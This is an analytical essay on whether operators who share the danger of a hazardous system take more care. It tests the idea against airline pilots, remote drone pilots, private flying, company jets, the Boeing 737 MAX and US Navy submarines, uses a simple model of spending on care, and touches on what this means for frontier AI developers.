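# Shared fate between operators and the public as a source of safety culture

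## What is shared fate, and how could it make people careful?

Shared fate means that the people who run or control a hazardous system suffer the same harm as the public if it fails. The airline captain is the usual example, because a captain who flies into a mountain dies with the passengers. Submarine crews and underground miners also work inside the hazard they help to control. A drone pilot at a ground station is not exposed to a crash, and an executive who sets an airline's maintenance budget is exposed only when flying on its planes.

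People often cite shared fate to explain why airlines are so safe, and its absence to explain why some other industry is not. People now apply the same argument to artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may endanger people who never use their products, and it is unclear how much of that danger the developers share. If they share little of it, a government could try to substitute something else, such as money that the company forfeits after an accident, personal liability for executives, or insurance priced by risk. Any substitute would have to copy whatever feature of shared danger makes people careful, if shared danger does make them careful.

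### The claim

The everyday version of the claim is that pilots will be careful because they are on board too. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, came close to saying this in *Criminal Liability & Aircraft Accident Investigation*, a 2003 article against prosecuting crews after accidents. ALPA wrote that pilots "always end up at the scene of the mishap, alive or dead".

The best-known scholarly version of shared fate is "skin in the game". Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose action might harm others should have to bear some of the damage, in any context. Their oldest example is Hammurabi's code, which about 3,800 years ago required a builder to be put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the house than the client or any inspector can find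 out, and he can hide cost-cutting most easily in the foundation. The penalty gives him a reason to do the work properly even though outsiders cannot check it.

Suppose that an operator takes a share of the profit in every good period, gets nothing in a bad one, and loses the post after the first bad period. If each period goes well with probability F, the operator can expect F/(1−F) paid periods. That is 9 periods when F is 0.90 and 99 when F is 0.99. The operator therefore gains by making losses rarer, even if this makes the eventual loss so large that the enterprise loses money on average, because the size of the loss does not affect the operator's pay. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss.

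Taleb and Sandis add that exposure to danger also works as a filter. Bad drivers share the danger of the road, so sooner or later many of them crash and stop driving, and the remaining drivers are better on average even if nobody has become more careful. But the filter depends on accidents, and Taleb and Sandis expect it to remove the merely deluded only in the long term. It would remove almost nobody in time to prevent a disaster that happens once in a generation.

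Skin in the game is also a broader idea than shared fate. The loss has to hurt enough to deter carelessness, but it can be money, or the future income of a surgeon whose mistakes patients can see. Shared fate is the special case in which operators risk the same kind of harm as the public. Much of the interest in bonds and liability rests on the hope that financial losses can make people careful without shared fate.

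### What safety culture means

Shared fate is supposed to produce a safety culture, meaning the shared values and practices that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety and how it learns of hazards. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident and gave the standard definition in *Safety Culture* (1991). It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided safety culture into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the attitude of staff in responding to that framework. It expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it attached a long set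 of questions for self-examination. The IAEA has since widened the wording on its *Safety culture* page from nuclear plant safety to "protection and safety issues".

Britain's Health and Safety Commission published a longer definition in 1993, written by its advisory committee on nuclear installations. In the version on Human Factors 101's *Safety culture* page, a safety culture comes from people's values, attitudes, perceptions, skills and habits, both individually and in groups. These determine how committed an organisation is to managing health and safety, how it does so, and how well. In a good safety culture, people trust what others tell them, agree that safety is important and believe that preventive measures work.

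The psychologist James Reason found the IAEA's wording closer to an ideal than to a method and thought the British one more useful. In Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book on organisational accidents, he broke the idea into four parts that managers could build:

- In a reporting culture, people tell the organisation about their own errors and near-misses.
- In a just culture, people trust that they can give such information safely, and they also know which acts (sabotage, say, or drug use on duty) will still bring punishment.
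- In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency from the normal hierarchy to the experts on the spot, and returns afterwards.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its safety information and carries out major reforms when it needs them.

Together the four make what Reason calls an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate the system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe. He thought cultural differences were the most likely main cause of the very large differences in risk between airlines.

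None of these definitions mentions whether the staff are themselves in danger. In principle, people who face no danger could have a safety culture, and people in great danger could lack one. Reason does say that the culture draws its power from "not forgetting to be afraid". But he thinks that when accidents are rare, the best and perhaps only way to keep people wary is to gather data on incidents and near-misses. Shared fate might even make that data harder to gather. A pilot who fears dying has a strong reason to avoid errors, but a pilot who survives one has a reason to keep quiet about it, unless the organisation has promised to protect those who report.

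*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, warns against treating safety culture as a component that an organisation can install. It argues that culture determines which actions people see as available and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. Similarly, sharing the danger may give someone a motive to object, but it doesn't determine whether objecting is normal in that workplace.

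### Who is in danger, and who decides

The sociologist Charles Perrow sorted the victims of high-risk technology into four classes in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which are described in detail in *Book Review*, a handout from an Ohio University course. First-party victims are the operators and other workers on the site. Second-party victims are users, such as passengers on a ship or the truck driver who delivers to a chemical plant. They have usually accepted some of the risk, though an unemployed person may not feel free to turn down a dangerous job. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. The fourth class is unborn children and future generations. Radiation and toxic chemicals can injure them, and they get none of the benefit.

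Shared fate ties operators closely to users on an aircraft or a ship, but the tie is much looser in a chemical plant. A few skilled people usually run the process from a control room, so most serious accidents would hurt few workers. The catastrophic risk falls on the neighbours and on people not yet born, whose fate operators cannot share wherever they work.

Here, an operator is a person who directly runs a hazardous system. Owners, managers and designers decide how it is run, usually from somewhere else. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* places operators, including airline pilots and ships' officers, at the lowest level of the organisation and says they are generally the first to be blamed. After much of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, investigators blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency cooling water. The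 operators had been trained to do this, and the designers had not foreseen that pockets of steam could give the control room misleading information.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also emphasizes the role of management. Its *Why is organisational culture important?* notes that companies use "safety culture" to mean whether employees follow the rules, and reports that the culture and style of management matter even more, for example an unconscious bias for production over safety. It says a common mistake is to examine only the staff below the manager who ordered the examination. This is a problem for the shared fate argument, because the people whose lives are at stake are mostly operators, and much of the risk comes from decisions they do not make.

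### Four ways that danger could produce care

The simplest way shared fate could make people careful is through self-protection. People who expect that an accident would kill them have a selfish reason to prevent it, and their precautions also protect everyone else at risk. But this helps the public only with hazards that also threaten the operators. A refinery worker's fear of falling from a ladder, for example, doesn't make the town next door any safer.

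Someone inside a system gets first-hand knowledge of it by feeling the vibration and smelling the smoke, often before any instrument registers a fault. In *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'*, Joslin considers airliners that might one day have a safety pilot on the ground. He notes that present ground stations give remote pilots mainly a picture with a limited field of view. He proposes adding engine noise, vibration and even smells, which he calls a "virtual shared fate". If that worked, the extra knowledge would come from presence, or the feeling of presence, and an engineer could provide it to someone who was in no danger.

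An operator who shares the risk gives customers a credible signal of safety. Passengers cannot inspect the engines, but they can see that a pilot who understands engines has chosen to fly with them. Taleb and Sandis describe a private contract of this kind, "I buy your goods if you use them", which needs no regulator. Joslin reports that numerous surveys and studies find passengers reluctant to fly without a pilot on board, although he doubts that many of them have the concept of shared fate in mind. The signal affects safety indirectly, by helping customers avoid unsafe aircraft, which costs the owners money.

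Joint pressure arises when the people in danger include some whom the owners or the government must listen to. Perrow used this to explain why passenger aviation reformed itself faster than shipping. *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, lists his reasons: a pilots' union, members of Congress who fly, identifiable victims and culprits, easy access to the courts, and customers who can decide not to travel. At sea, the victims are mostly poorly organised, low-status workers, and the victims of a spill are anonymous and suffer later. In the words of one post, "Elites do not sail on Liberian tankers". The crews of those tankers share the fate of their ships completely, but no one on board with them has influence over the people in charge.

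### What has to be true for it to work

Self-protection needs real exposure, an accurate belief about the risk, and the power to stop. The other three ways need them in different degrees.

Exposure is real when the person cannot avoid it. Taleb and Sandis want helicopter repairers to be ready for random flights on the machines they maintain. The flights need to be random because a repairer who chose them could choose the good helicopters. Exposure also has to be real to work as a signal, since a chef who eats from a separate pot gives diners no evidence about their own food. First-hand knowledge can survive without real exposure, if Joslin is right about the noises and smells.

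Accurate beliefs about risk are harder to secure, because people learn slowly from rare accidents. An operator who has run a plant for twenty years without a disaster has learned very little about whether the yearly chance of one is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Taleb and Sandis emphasize this problem, and in a footnote they mention a case that counts against a simple reading of their rule. Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident chief executives put a disproportionate amount of their own money into their companies and took more risk as a result. Taleb and Sandis reply that the rule is necessary but may not be sufficient.

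A person's position in the hierarchy also affects what they believe about risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which applies established risk management to AI companies, observes that people several levels below senior management create and notice the risks, and that a poor culture can lead leaders to systematically underestimate them. So the person who knows the most about a risk is often not the one with the largest budget. Reason's reporting culture is a remedy for this underestimation.

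Operators also need the power to stop. US aviation rule 91.3 makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. A post on the pilots' site Just Helicopters, about a dispute over passenger harnesses, cites the rule to argue that pilots who doubted the flights were safe should have stopped flying and taken the matter up with management. That is right under the rule, but a pilot who refuses to fly may be risking a job. Perrow thought operators routinely worked under "production pressures" that left them unable to follow every safety rule and still produce enough to stay employed. A pilot in that position is exposed to the danger and quite possibly knows about it, but takes off anyway. Culture matters here because, as *Unsafe at any AUC* argues, it can make a refusal to proceed more legitimate.

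### A model of the choice

A simple model shows how exposure and belief combine. Somebody decides how much to spend on care, x. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes total harm H. Society would like to keep the sum of the two costs as low as possible:

x + p(x)·H

The decision-maker counts the harm differently, in two respects. Only a fraction of it falls on the decision-maker, and this is the borne share, s. The decision-maker may also be wrong about the probability. The belief factor, b, is the probability the decision-maker believes in divided by the true one, so b = 1 means a correct belief and b = 0.2 means a fivefold underestimate. The decision-maker therefore minimises

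x + p(x)·b·s·H

Suppose the harm H is 1,000 and p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/10), with all money in millions of dollars. With no spending on care, the chance of an accident is 10%, and each extra 10 million cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The decision-maker spends until the last million reduces the expected loss, as the decision-maker counts it, by exactly one million. This gives x = 10·ln(10·b·s), where the true probability of an accident is 1% divided by b·s. If b·s is 0.1 or less, the decision-maker spends nothing and the probability stays at 10%.

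| Case | b | s | Spending on care | Accident probability | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exposure, true belief | 1 | 1 | 23.0 | 1% | 33.0 |
| One fifth of the harm, true belief | 1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 5% | 56.9 |
| Full exposure, fivefold underestimate | 0.2 | 1 | 6.9 | 5% | 56.9 |
| One fifth of the harm, fivefold underestimate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

A decision-maker who bears all the harm and judges the risk correctly makes the choice society wants. One who bears only a fifth of the harm spends 6.9 million, less than a third as much, and the accident becomes five times as likely. One who bears all the harm but underestimates the risk fivefold gets the same poor result. The last two cases would look alike from outside, but the person who bears a fifth of the harm knows that the risk is 5% and tolerates it because most of the harm falls on others. The person who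 underestimates the risk believes it is 1%, the level a well-informed person in the same position would have chosen. That person needs better information, because s is already 1 and more exposure cannot help.

Because b and s multiply, moderate failures of both kinds make an accident much more likely. Halving both b and s makes it four times as likely.

Airline captains take care, but the model, taken literally, predicts that they would spend nothing on it, because a captain who dies with 199 passengers bears only one two-hundredth of the deaths (s = 0.005). One reason for the discrepancy must be that captains value their own lives far above a two-hundredth of the total. Another is that they pay little of the cost of care. For example, the airline buys the fuel when a captain diverts around a storm. If the decision-maker pays only a fraction c of the cost of care, b·s/c replaces b·s in the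 formula, so a tiny share of the harm is enough to motivate care if the share of the cost is just as tiny. An owner who pays the whole cost needs a larger share of the harm to have the same incentive.

The model leaves out the gains from moving quickly. Care often takes time, and the delay can cost more than the care itself. Suppose that each million spent on care also delays a product enough to lose the company another million in profit. Then a fully exposed and perfectly informed decision-maker spends 16.1 million on care instead of 23.0 million, and the accident probability doubles to 2%. If the lost profit reflects a real loss to everyone, for example because patients wait longer for a drug, the lower spending may also be best for society. But if the profit merely moves to a competitor who launched first, the delay costs society nothing, and spending 23.0 million would still be best for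 society.

It also leaves out accidents that care does not prevent. Perrow's "normal accidents" happen when small failures interact in ways nobody anticipated, in systems too tightly linked to stop the spread. In the purest cases, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Of roughly 3,000 event reports a year from US nuclear plants, he estimated that a tenth described real accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10% of those were normal accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. Perrow recommended abandoning, scaling back or redesigning systems that are prone to such accidents and could cause a catastrophe. Putting the operators in greater danger would not help.

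The model's largest omission is that real systems have several decision-makers. An owner sets the maintenance budget, a designer has moved on to other work, and an operator runs the system every day. Each has a different s, b and amount of room to act. Suppose the owner spends 6.9 million, as in the second row of the table, and the operator, fully exposed and well informed, can add care worth at most 3 million by being alert and refusing the worst jobs. The operator's care then lowers the probability of an accident from 5% to 3.7%. Even though the operator has done everything that self-protection would motivate, the accident is still nearly four times as likely as it should be.

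## Are pilots safer because they are on board?

Agur (2011), in *Co-Responsible for Safety*, recounts a conversation with the chief executive of a major company about whether people trust their pilots as they trust their doctors. The executive saw one major difference: "If my pilots make a mistake, they die, too." He added that his pilots were not suicidal. Agur, a consultant to companies that run their own aircraft, thought many passengers believed the same.

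Agur contrasts this with a story from Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, who believed that trust was not enough. Sumwalt's father co-owned a construction company with a private plane. Its chief pilot, a retired Navy commander, had earned the owners' trust, and when they later bought another plane, they trusted a new chief pilot just as deeply. On a foggy approach to Hot Springs, Virginia, the new pilot descended below the height at which pilots must either see the runway or climb away, and flew into trees. All six people on board, including Sumwalt's father, escaped as the plane caught fire.

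That pilot could easily have died, and took the risk anyway. But one crash is weak evidence against the claim that pilots on board crash less often than they would if they were somewhere safe. The executive's remark also doesn't apply to the rare pilot who means to crash. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, and Joslin, who otherwise worries about moving pilots to the ground, accepts that control from the ground might have prevented it.

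### Remote pilots

Military drones are the nearest thing to an experiment, because the armed forces took the pilots out of the aircraft and kept accident records. Hobbs reports in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that in the early 2000s some drones had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of general aviation (civil flying other than scheduled airlines). The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its drones and 4.4 for its crewed aircraft, and thought it was probably undercounting the drone accidents. In 2015 the US Air Force lost MQ-9 Reapers, which are large armed drones, in accidents at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft.

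The gap has since narrowed, but remote pilots still do worse. In fiscal 2023, the Air Force had 2.91 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours with unmanned aircraft and 1.18 with crewed ones, according to Air Force Times. Serious accidents are those that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or do more than about $2 million in damage, so the ratio of two and a half isn't directly comparable with the tenfold gap in destroyed aircraft in 2015.

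Joslin attributes some of this to the loss of shared fate. He finds a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots in the accident reports, and says it led to needlessly risky manoeuvres. He also quotes recordings of the crews, including "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." That does sound detached, but a calm voice during a crash is poor evidence of how carefully the crew flew beforehand, and nobody was on the aircraft to be frightened for.

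A larger problem is that drones also differed from crewed aircraft in almost every other way. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed accident records from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. It found that human factors played a part in between 21% and 68% of accidents, depending on the aircraft, and that for most types mechanical or electrical failure was a bigger cause than human error. Hobbs adds that the makers used uncertified parts and left out backup systems. Newer drones have also broken down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* traces the crash to a ring with a history of excessive wear, a fault that a pilot's fear for their own safety could not have fixed.

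Many of the human errors also had little to do with attitude. A pilot standing beside the runway controlled the Army's Hunter drone during takeoff and landing, using a handset like those used for model aircraft. When the Hunter flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed from the pilot's point of view. Of the 15 Hunter accidents that involved human factors, seven happened during landing. Hobbs quotes a remote pilot who shut down the engine while trying to lower the landing gear, because the two buttons were next to each other. He also describes a NASA drone whose pilot needed seven steps with a trackball and menus to answer a routine air traffic control request, a task that takes one step in a cockpit.

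A command sent to a remotely piloted aircraft by satellite can take a second or more to produce a visible response, and the radio link sometimes drops out altogether. The pilot therefore has to treat each command as possibly the last one to get through, since a turn towards a mountain that was meant to be brief becomes permanent if the link fails before the pilot can correct it. Remote pilots also lack the sensations that Joslin wants to restore. One pilot quoted in Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft* compared this to losing "four of my five senses".

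The poor equipment was partly a result of having nobody on board. A Shadow drone cost about $325,000, and Williams notes that most military drones were too cheap to warrant the kind of accident investigation that crewed aircraft get. Until shortly before his report, the Army classified its drones as vehicles and handled their crashes like truck crashes. A buyer who doesn't have to protect a pilot can sensibly spend less on backup systems and on investigating failures. So removing pilots probably did make the aircraft less safe, but largely by changing the choices of buyers and designers, who had never been on board.

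### New aircraft crash more

Age also complicates the comparison, because new types of aircraft crash more than old ones, crewed or not. Comparisons in the 2000s set new drones against crewed types that had already flown millions of hours. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, corrected for this by comparing the Reaper with six crewed Air Force types at the same stage of service. The table gives each type's serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, from its entry into service until it reached the stated total of hours.

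| Aircraft | Pilot | 100,000 hours | 225,000 hours | 506,250 hours | 1,139,063 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | remote | 11.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | on board | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| F-15 | on board | 10.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| A-10 | on board | 12.6 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| U-2 | on board | 13.3 | 7.7 | 6.1 | not reached |
| B-1 | on board | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | not reached |
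| F-22 | on board | 6.4 | 5.8 | not reached | not reached |

On these numbers, the Reaper did better than the F-16 and about as well as the other aircraft. But Jaussi and Hoffmann's chi-square test is only weak evidence that it matched the others. They applied the test to running totals, where each figure includes the one before it, and they admit this is not a typical use. With three data points for the F-22, the test would have missed quite a large difference.

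Comparing the Reaper with the F-15, F-16 and A-10 is also unfair, because those jets passed a million hours in the 1980s, when military flying in general was more dangerous. The F-22 is the best match, as it reached 100,000 hours within a year of the Reaper. The published rates imply that the Reaper had 11 or 12 serious accidents in its first 100,000 hours and about 3 in the next 125,000, while the F-22 had about 6 and then about 7. These counts are small and approximate, but they seem to fit early defects in the drone better than pilots who didn't care.

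The gap remained in 2023, when the Reaper was no longer new. Some of it must come from the mix of aircraft, since the crewed total includes many types that are very different from a single-engine drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the Air Force compared its drones with the F-16, which also has a single engine, in fiscal 2011, the drones had the lower rate, at 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 hours. If losing shared fate does raise the accident rate of drones, it probably does so by much less than the tenfold gap of 2015 or the 300-fold gap of the early 2000s.

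### Do remote pilots take more risks?

Accident rates combine many causes, so I look here at the kinds of mistakes crews make. If remote pilots were reckless, bad decisions and broken rules should make up a larger share of their errors than of crewed pilots' errors. Jaussi and Hoffmann's review found that slips of skill were the most common crew error in more than 16,000 accidents to crewed aircraft, followed by bad decisions and then misperceptions. Three studies of the Predator and Reaper found the same order. Army drones were different, according to figures that Williams cites. Of 18 accidents that involved human error, 6 involved a bad decision, 4 a slip of skill and 2 a deliberate violation. I would not conclude much from a difference of two accidents.

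The best case for Joslin's view is a Predator that crashed near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in March 2013 while a crew in Fargo, North Dakota, was flying it. A weather technician advised the crew to leave the area by 10:00 because a storm front was coming. Then a base that expected an attack at any moment asked for support, and the crew and the technician agreed that the Predator could stay until 10:30 at the latest. Lightning struck the ground within ten nautical miles at 9:56. The crew turned for home at 10:28, and the Predator entered cloud at 10:35. The link was lost four minutes later, after what investigators concluded was a lightning strike.

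Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew may have stayed because a crash could not hurt them. That seems quite likely, but staying may also have been the right decision, since the aircraft was empty and the people who stood to gain were soldiers expecting an attack. Moving a pilot to the ground reduces the pilot's share of the harm, but it also reduces the total harm, because there is one fewer life to lose. Remote pilots should take more risks with an empty aircraft than they would if they were on board. Their record therefore can't show what they would do with passengers, which is the case that worries Joslin. Air traffic controllers already look after passengers without sharing their danger.

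Sometimes the pilot's absence helps people on the ground. Hobbs points out that a pilot on board who loses an engine will try to save the aircraft and everyone in it, whereas a remote pilot can also choose to crash it somewhere empty. Before flying a drone over wildfires in the western United States in 2007, NASA picked out more than 280 places where the drone could come down.

### Motion cues

If danger makes pilots careful, the feeling of danger might too. Joslin says that in numerous studies, remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively when motion was added to their ground control stations. He gives no numbers and doesn't name the studies, so the size of the effect is unclear. Driving simulators have produced similar results. Siegler and colleagues found that motion kept drivers from braking unrealistically hard.

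I doubt that this is evidence about shared fate, because pilots know a moving seat can't kill them. More likely, the motion lets pilots feel how hard they are turning, or just makes hard turns unpleasant. Pilots who can't feel the aircraft move can crash without being careless. In June 2016 a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet without noticing that the autopilot's minimum altitude was 9,000 feet. The Reaper began to climb, and the pilot, thinking something had failed, took manual control with a command that also switched off stall protection. The pilot then went back to the handover checklist and missed the stall warnings, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. In a cockpit the pilot would probably have felt the aircraft slowing.

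Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *A Motion for No Motion*, tested whether motion feedback helps people drive a real car remotely. Each participant drove the car round a small closed track in Delft from inside it, from a remote station with a moving platform, and from the same station with the platform still. They followed a lane, avoided obstacles, braked and crossed bumps, and the order of the three conditions varied between participants. Motion did not significantly improve remote driving. Participants drove significantly worse remotely than from inside the car, with or without motion.

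The track limited remote driving to 11 km/h, where there isn't much motion to feel, so these results don't contradict the ones Joslin mentions. At that speed, with a safety driver to step in, the people inside the car were in almost no danger either. They still drove better, so fear can't explain the difference.

### Airline against airline

Every airline puts its pilots on board, yet airlines' safety records differ widely, which suggests that the pilots' presence isn't the main reason for safety. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. These airlines flew much the same types of aircraft, with crews trained and licensed to very similar standards. The figures came from a Flight Safety Foundation committee by way of an insurer,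 and Reason doesn't explain how the committee calculated them. Fatal accidents are so rare that a single airline's record over a short period is mostly luck, so the exact factor is somewhat doubtful.

The gap is about the same size in newer figures. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who sorted countries into three tiers by safety record. From 2018 to 2022, the death risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in each of the top two tiers and 36.5 times the top-tier rate in the third. The sorting itself creates part of the gap, but I don't think it explains most of it.

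Barnett's figures over time are harder to explain by shared fate, because pilots were on board throughout. Worldwide, the risk of dying fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Barnett credits technology such as collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

Shared fate can't explain why some airlines are safer than others, because all airlines have it, but it could still keep all of them above some minimum level of safety. Whatever it contributes, other causes can still make airlines differ by a factor of about 40.

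Among the other causes, Reason mainly emphasized safety culture. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* gives an economist's explanation, starting from a fact that complicates Reason's. Airlines of the same type in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. The big differences are between regions and between types of airline, which suggests that national regulation and money matter a good deal, unless culture also happens to differ mainly between those groups.

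Savage's model balances the cost of prevention against expected losses, like the earlier model of care, but here the airline makes the decision. The airline chooses a level of safety S, the probability that a flight doesn't crash, and expects to lose (1−S)·D, where D is the cost of a crash to the airline, including the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost customers. The pilots' deaths add to D only through things like medical bills and lost productivity. Their fear of dying isn't included, because the airline, not the pilots, sets S.

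An airline would choose more safety than this balance requires if passengers paid more for it, but passengers can't see how safe an airline is. Every airline has a pilot on board, so seeing one doesn't help them choose between airlines. In US data for 1960–1985, even an airline that crashed lost only about 10 to 15% of one month's demand.

An airline's finances also have some effect on its accident rate. Savage describes a study by Rose of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, in which a fall in operating margin from average to one standard deviation below average was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held for small and middle-sized airlines but not for the largest. In Canada, smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents, although those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. American airlines that entered the market in the early 1990s had worse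 records than established ones, while those that entered in the early 1980s did not. Savage thinks inexperience is a more likely cause than greed. In all these cases, pilots at the airlines with worse records were as exposed to the risk of a crash as pilots at the others.

### Private flying

Private pilots share the fate of their aircraft more completely than anyone at an airline. Many own the aircraft, arrange its maintenance and decide for themselves whether to fly. Someone flying alone bears nearly all the harm of a crash, while an airline captain bears a tiny share. If exposure to harm mattered most, private flying ought to be the safest kind.

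Private flying is far more dangerous than airline travel. According to Commercial UAV News' *The Crude Reality of the Crewed Aviation Safety Record*, American general aviation averaged 1,167 accidents a year from 2013 to 2022, of which 210 were fatal, and had 4.8 accidents per 100,000 hours. That works out to about 0.86 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, so a one-hour private flight has roughly a 1 in 116,000 chance of ending in a fatal accident. An airline passenger in the United States has something like a 1 in 80 million chance of dying on a trip, which usually lasts longer. The private flight's risk is nearly 700 times higher. The two measures aren't the same, because some people survive fatal accidents, but no plausible correction would bring the ratio near 1.

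The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* compares its drones favorably with private flying, citing 3.23 drone losses per 100,000 hours against more than 12 accidents in general aviation. The comparison flatters the drones, since the general aviation figure includes accidents that only damaged the aircraft. Still, if being on board makes pilots safer, it is odd that private flying could make drones look good.

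Lack of fear can't explain the gap between private and airline flying, so the explanation must be in what surrounds the pilot. Airline crews train in a full-motion simulator twice a year, whereas an American private pilot needs only a short review with an instructor every two years. An airliner has two pilots, who can catch each other's errors. Full-time mechanics maintain it on a regulator-approved schedule. A dispatcher on the ground, who would survive any crash, must agree with the captain that the flight can go safely. Private pilots usually do all of this alone, often in a small aircraft with one engine. The accident figures can't separate these causes, and the aircraft themselves must account for some of the gap. But pilot error clearly accounts for a lot of it, since the pilot was at fault in 75% of the 952 non-commercial general aviation accidents in 2014.

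The airline also pays when its captain diverts, whereas a private pilot who turns back has to pay for the wasted fuel, find a hotel and perhaps miss the event they were flying to. Private pilots bear a larger share of the harm from an accident than captains do, but they also bear all the expense and inconvenience of avoiding one. Their incentive to take care may therefore not be much stronger than a captain's, and they have much less help.

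### When the boss is on board too

Company jets are unusual in that the people who set the budget also fly on the aircraft. Agur studied 57 owners: 48 companies with average revenues of nearly $15 billion, and nine individuals worth about $8 billion on average. Almost all of them wanted the best safety practices in the industry. But the average score in the dozens of audits his firm had carried out was 3.3, where 3.0 meant compliance with basic standards and 4.0 meant best practice. Bigger companies and richer owners did no better.

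These people had money and authority, and their own lives were at stake, yet they got less safety than they said they wanted. Some caused the shortfall themselves by pushing for longer crew duty days or by not letting the crew give a full safety briefing. Others spent heavily on the aircraft and skimped on pilots and training. Agur attributes the shortfall mostly to ignorance, since executives rarely understand aviation, seldom audit their flight departments, and assume that a pilot they like is a good one. In the model's terms, they bore a large share of the harm but had a low belief factor. The owners who got the safety they expected were those who asked for it clearly and consistently.

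Agur sells such audits, so he has a reason to find a gap, and his scores measure practices rather than crashes. Still, the chief executive who reasoned that his pilots would die too faced the same risk himself, and it hadn't led him to check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots bear the danger of design decisions that other people make at the manufacturer. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew had never heard of the system, and they fought it until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered it again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people, including both crews.

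More exposure could not have helped the Lion Air pilots, who were already fully exposed. Their belief factor for this hazard was zero because they could not take precautions against a system they did not know existed. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS because Boeing had told airlines about it after the first crash. They switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand and bring the nose back up. They knew about the danger and had every reason to avoid it, but by then they could not. Designers and managers on the ground could have prevented both accidents by using two sensors or by describing the system in the manual.

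## Did shared danger make submarines safe?

Submariners have almost no chance of escape if the hull fails at depth, so they share the fate of their vessel at least as fully as airline pilots do. That was as true in 1915 as it is now, but American submarines used to sink far more often. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, reports that the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one.

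The US Navy's submarines became safer after USS Thresher, a nuclear submarine, sank with everyone on board in April 1963. Within two months the Navy had set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Crews were on board both before and after the loss, so their exposure to the danger can't explain the improvement.

### The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class that could dive much deeper than earlier American submarines. On 10 April 1963, after nine months in the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in New England, it was diving to its test depth, the deepest it could safely operate. That was 1,300 feet, according to *USS Thresher* (2023) by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which is responsible for building and maintaining the Navy's ships. An escort ship on the surface received a message about "minor difficulties", and a few minutes later the submarine broke up. All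 129 people on board died, 17 of them civilians.

The Navy mainly suspected the pipes that carried sea water through the submarine to cool its machinery. These pipes were under the same pressure as the hull. Many of their joints were silver-brazed, meaning a worker heated the two pipes and let a melted silver alloy flow into the gap. A good weld is stronger, and until about 1962 the Navy had no reliable way to check a brazed joint without cutting it open.

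The Navy had plenty of warning, according to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a history written for the US Department of Energy. In November 1960 a pipe gave way on USS Barbel near its test depth, and the submarine took on about 18 tons of water before it reached the surface. USS Snook flooded in August 1961. The next month the deputy commander of the Atlantic submarine force complained that piping failures were happening with "alarming regularity". Thresher's captain, Dean Axene, wrote in November 1962 that flooding at test depth was the submarine's greatest potential danger.

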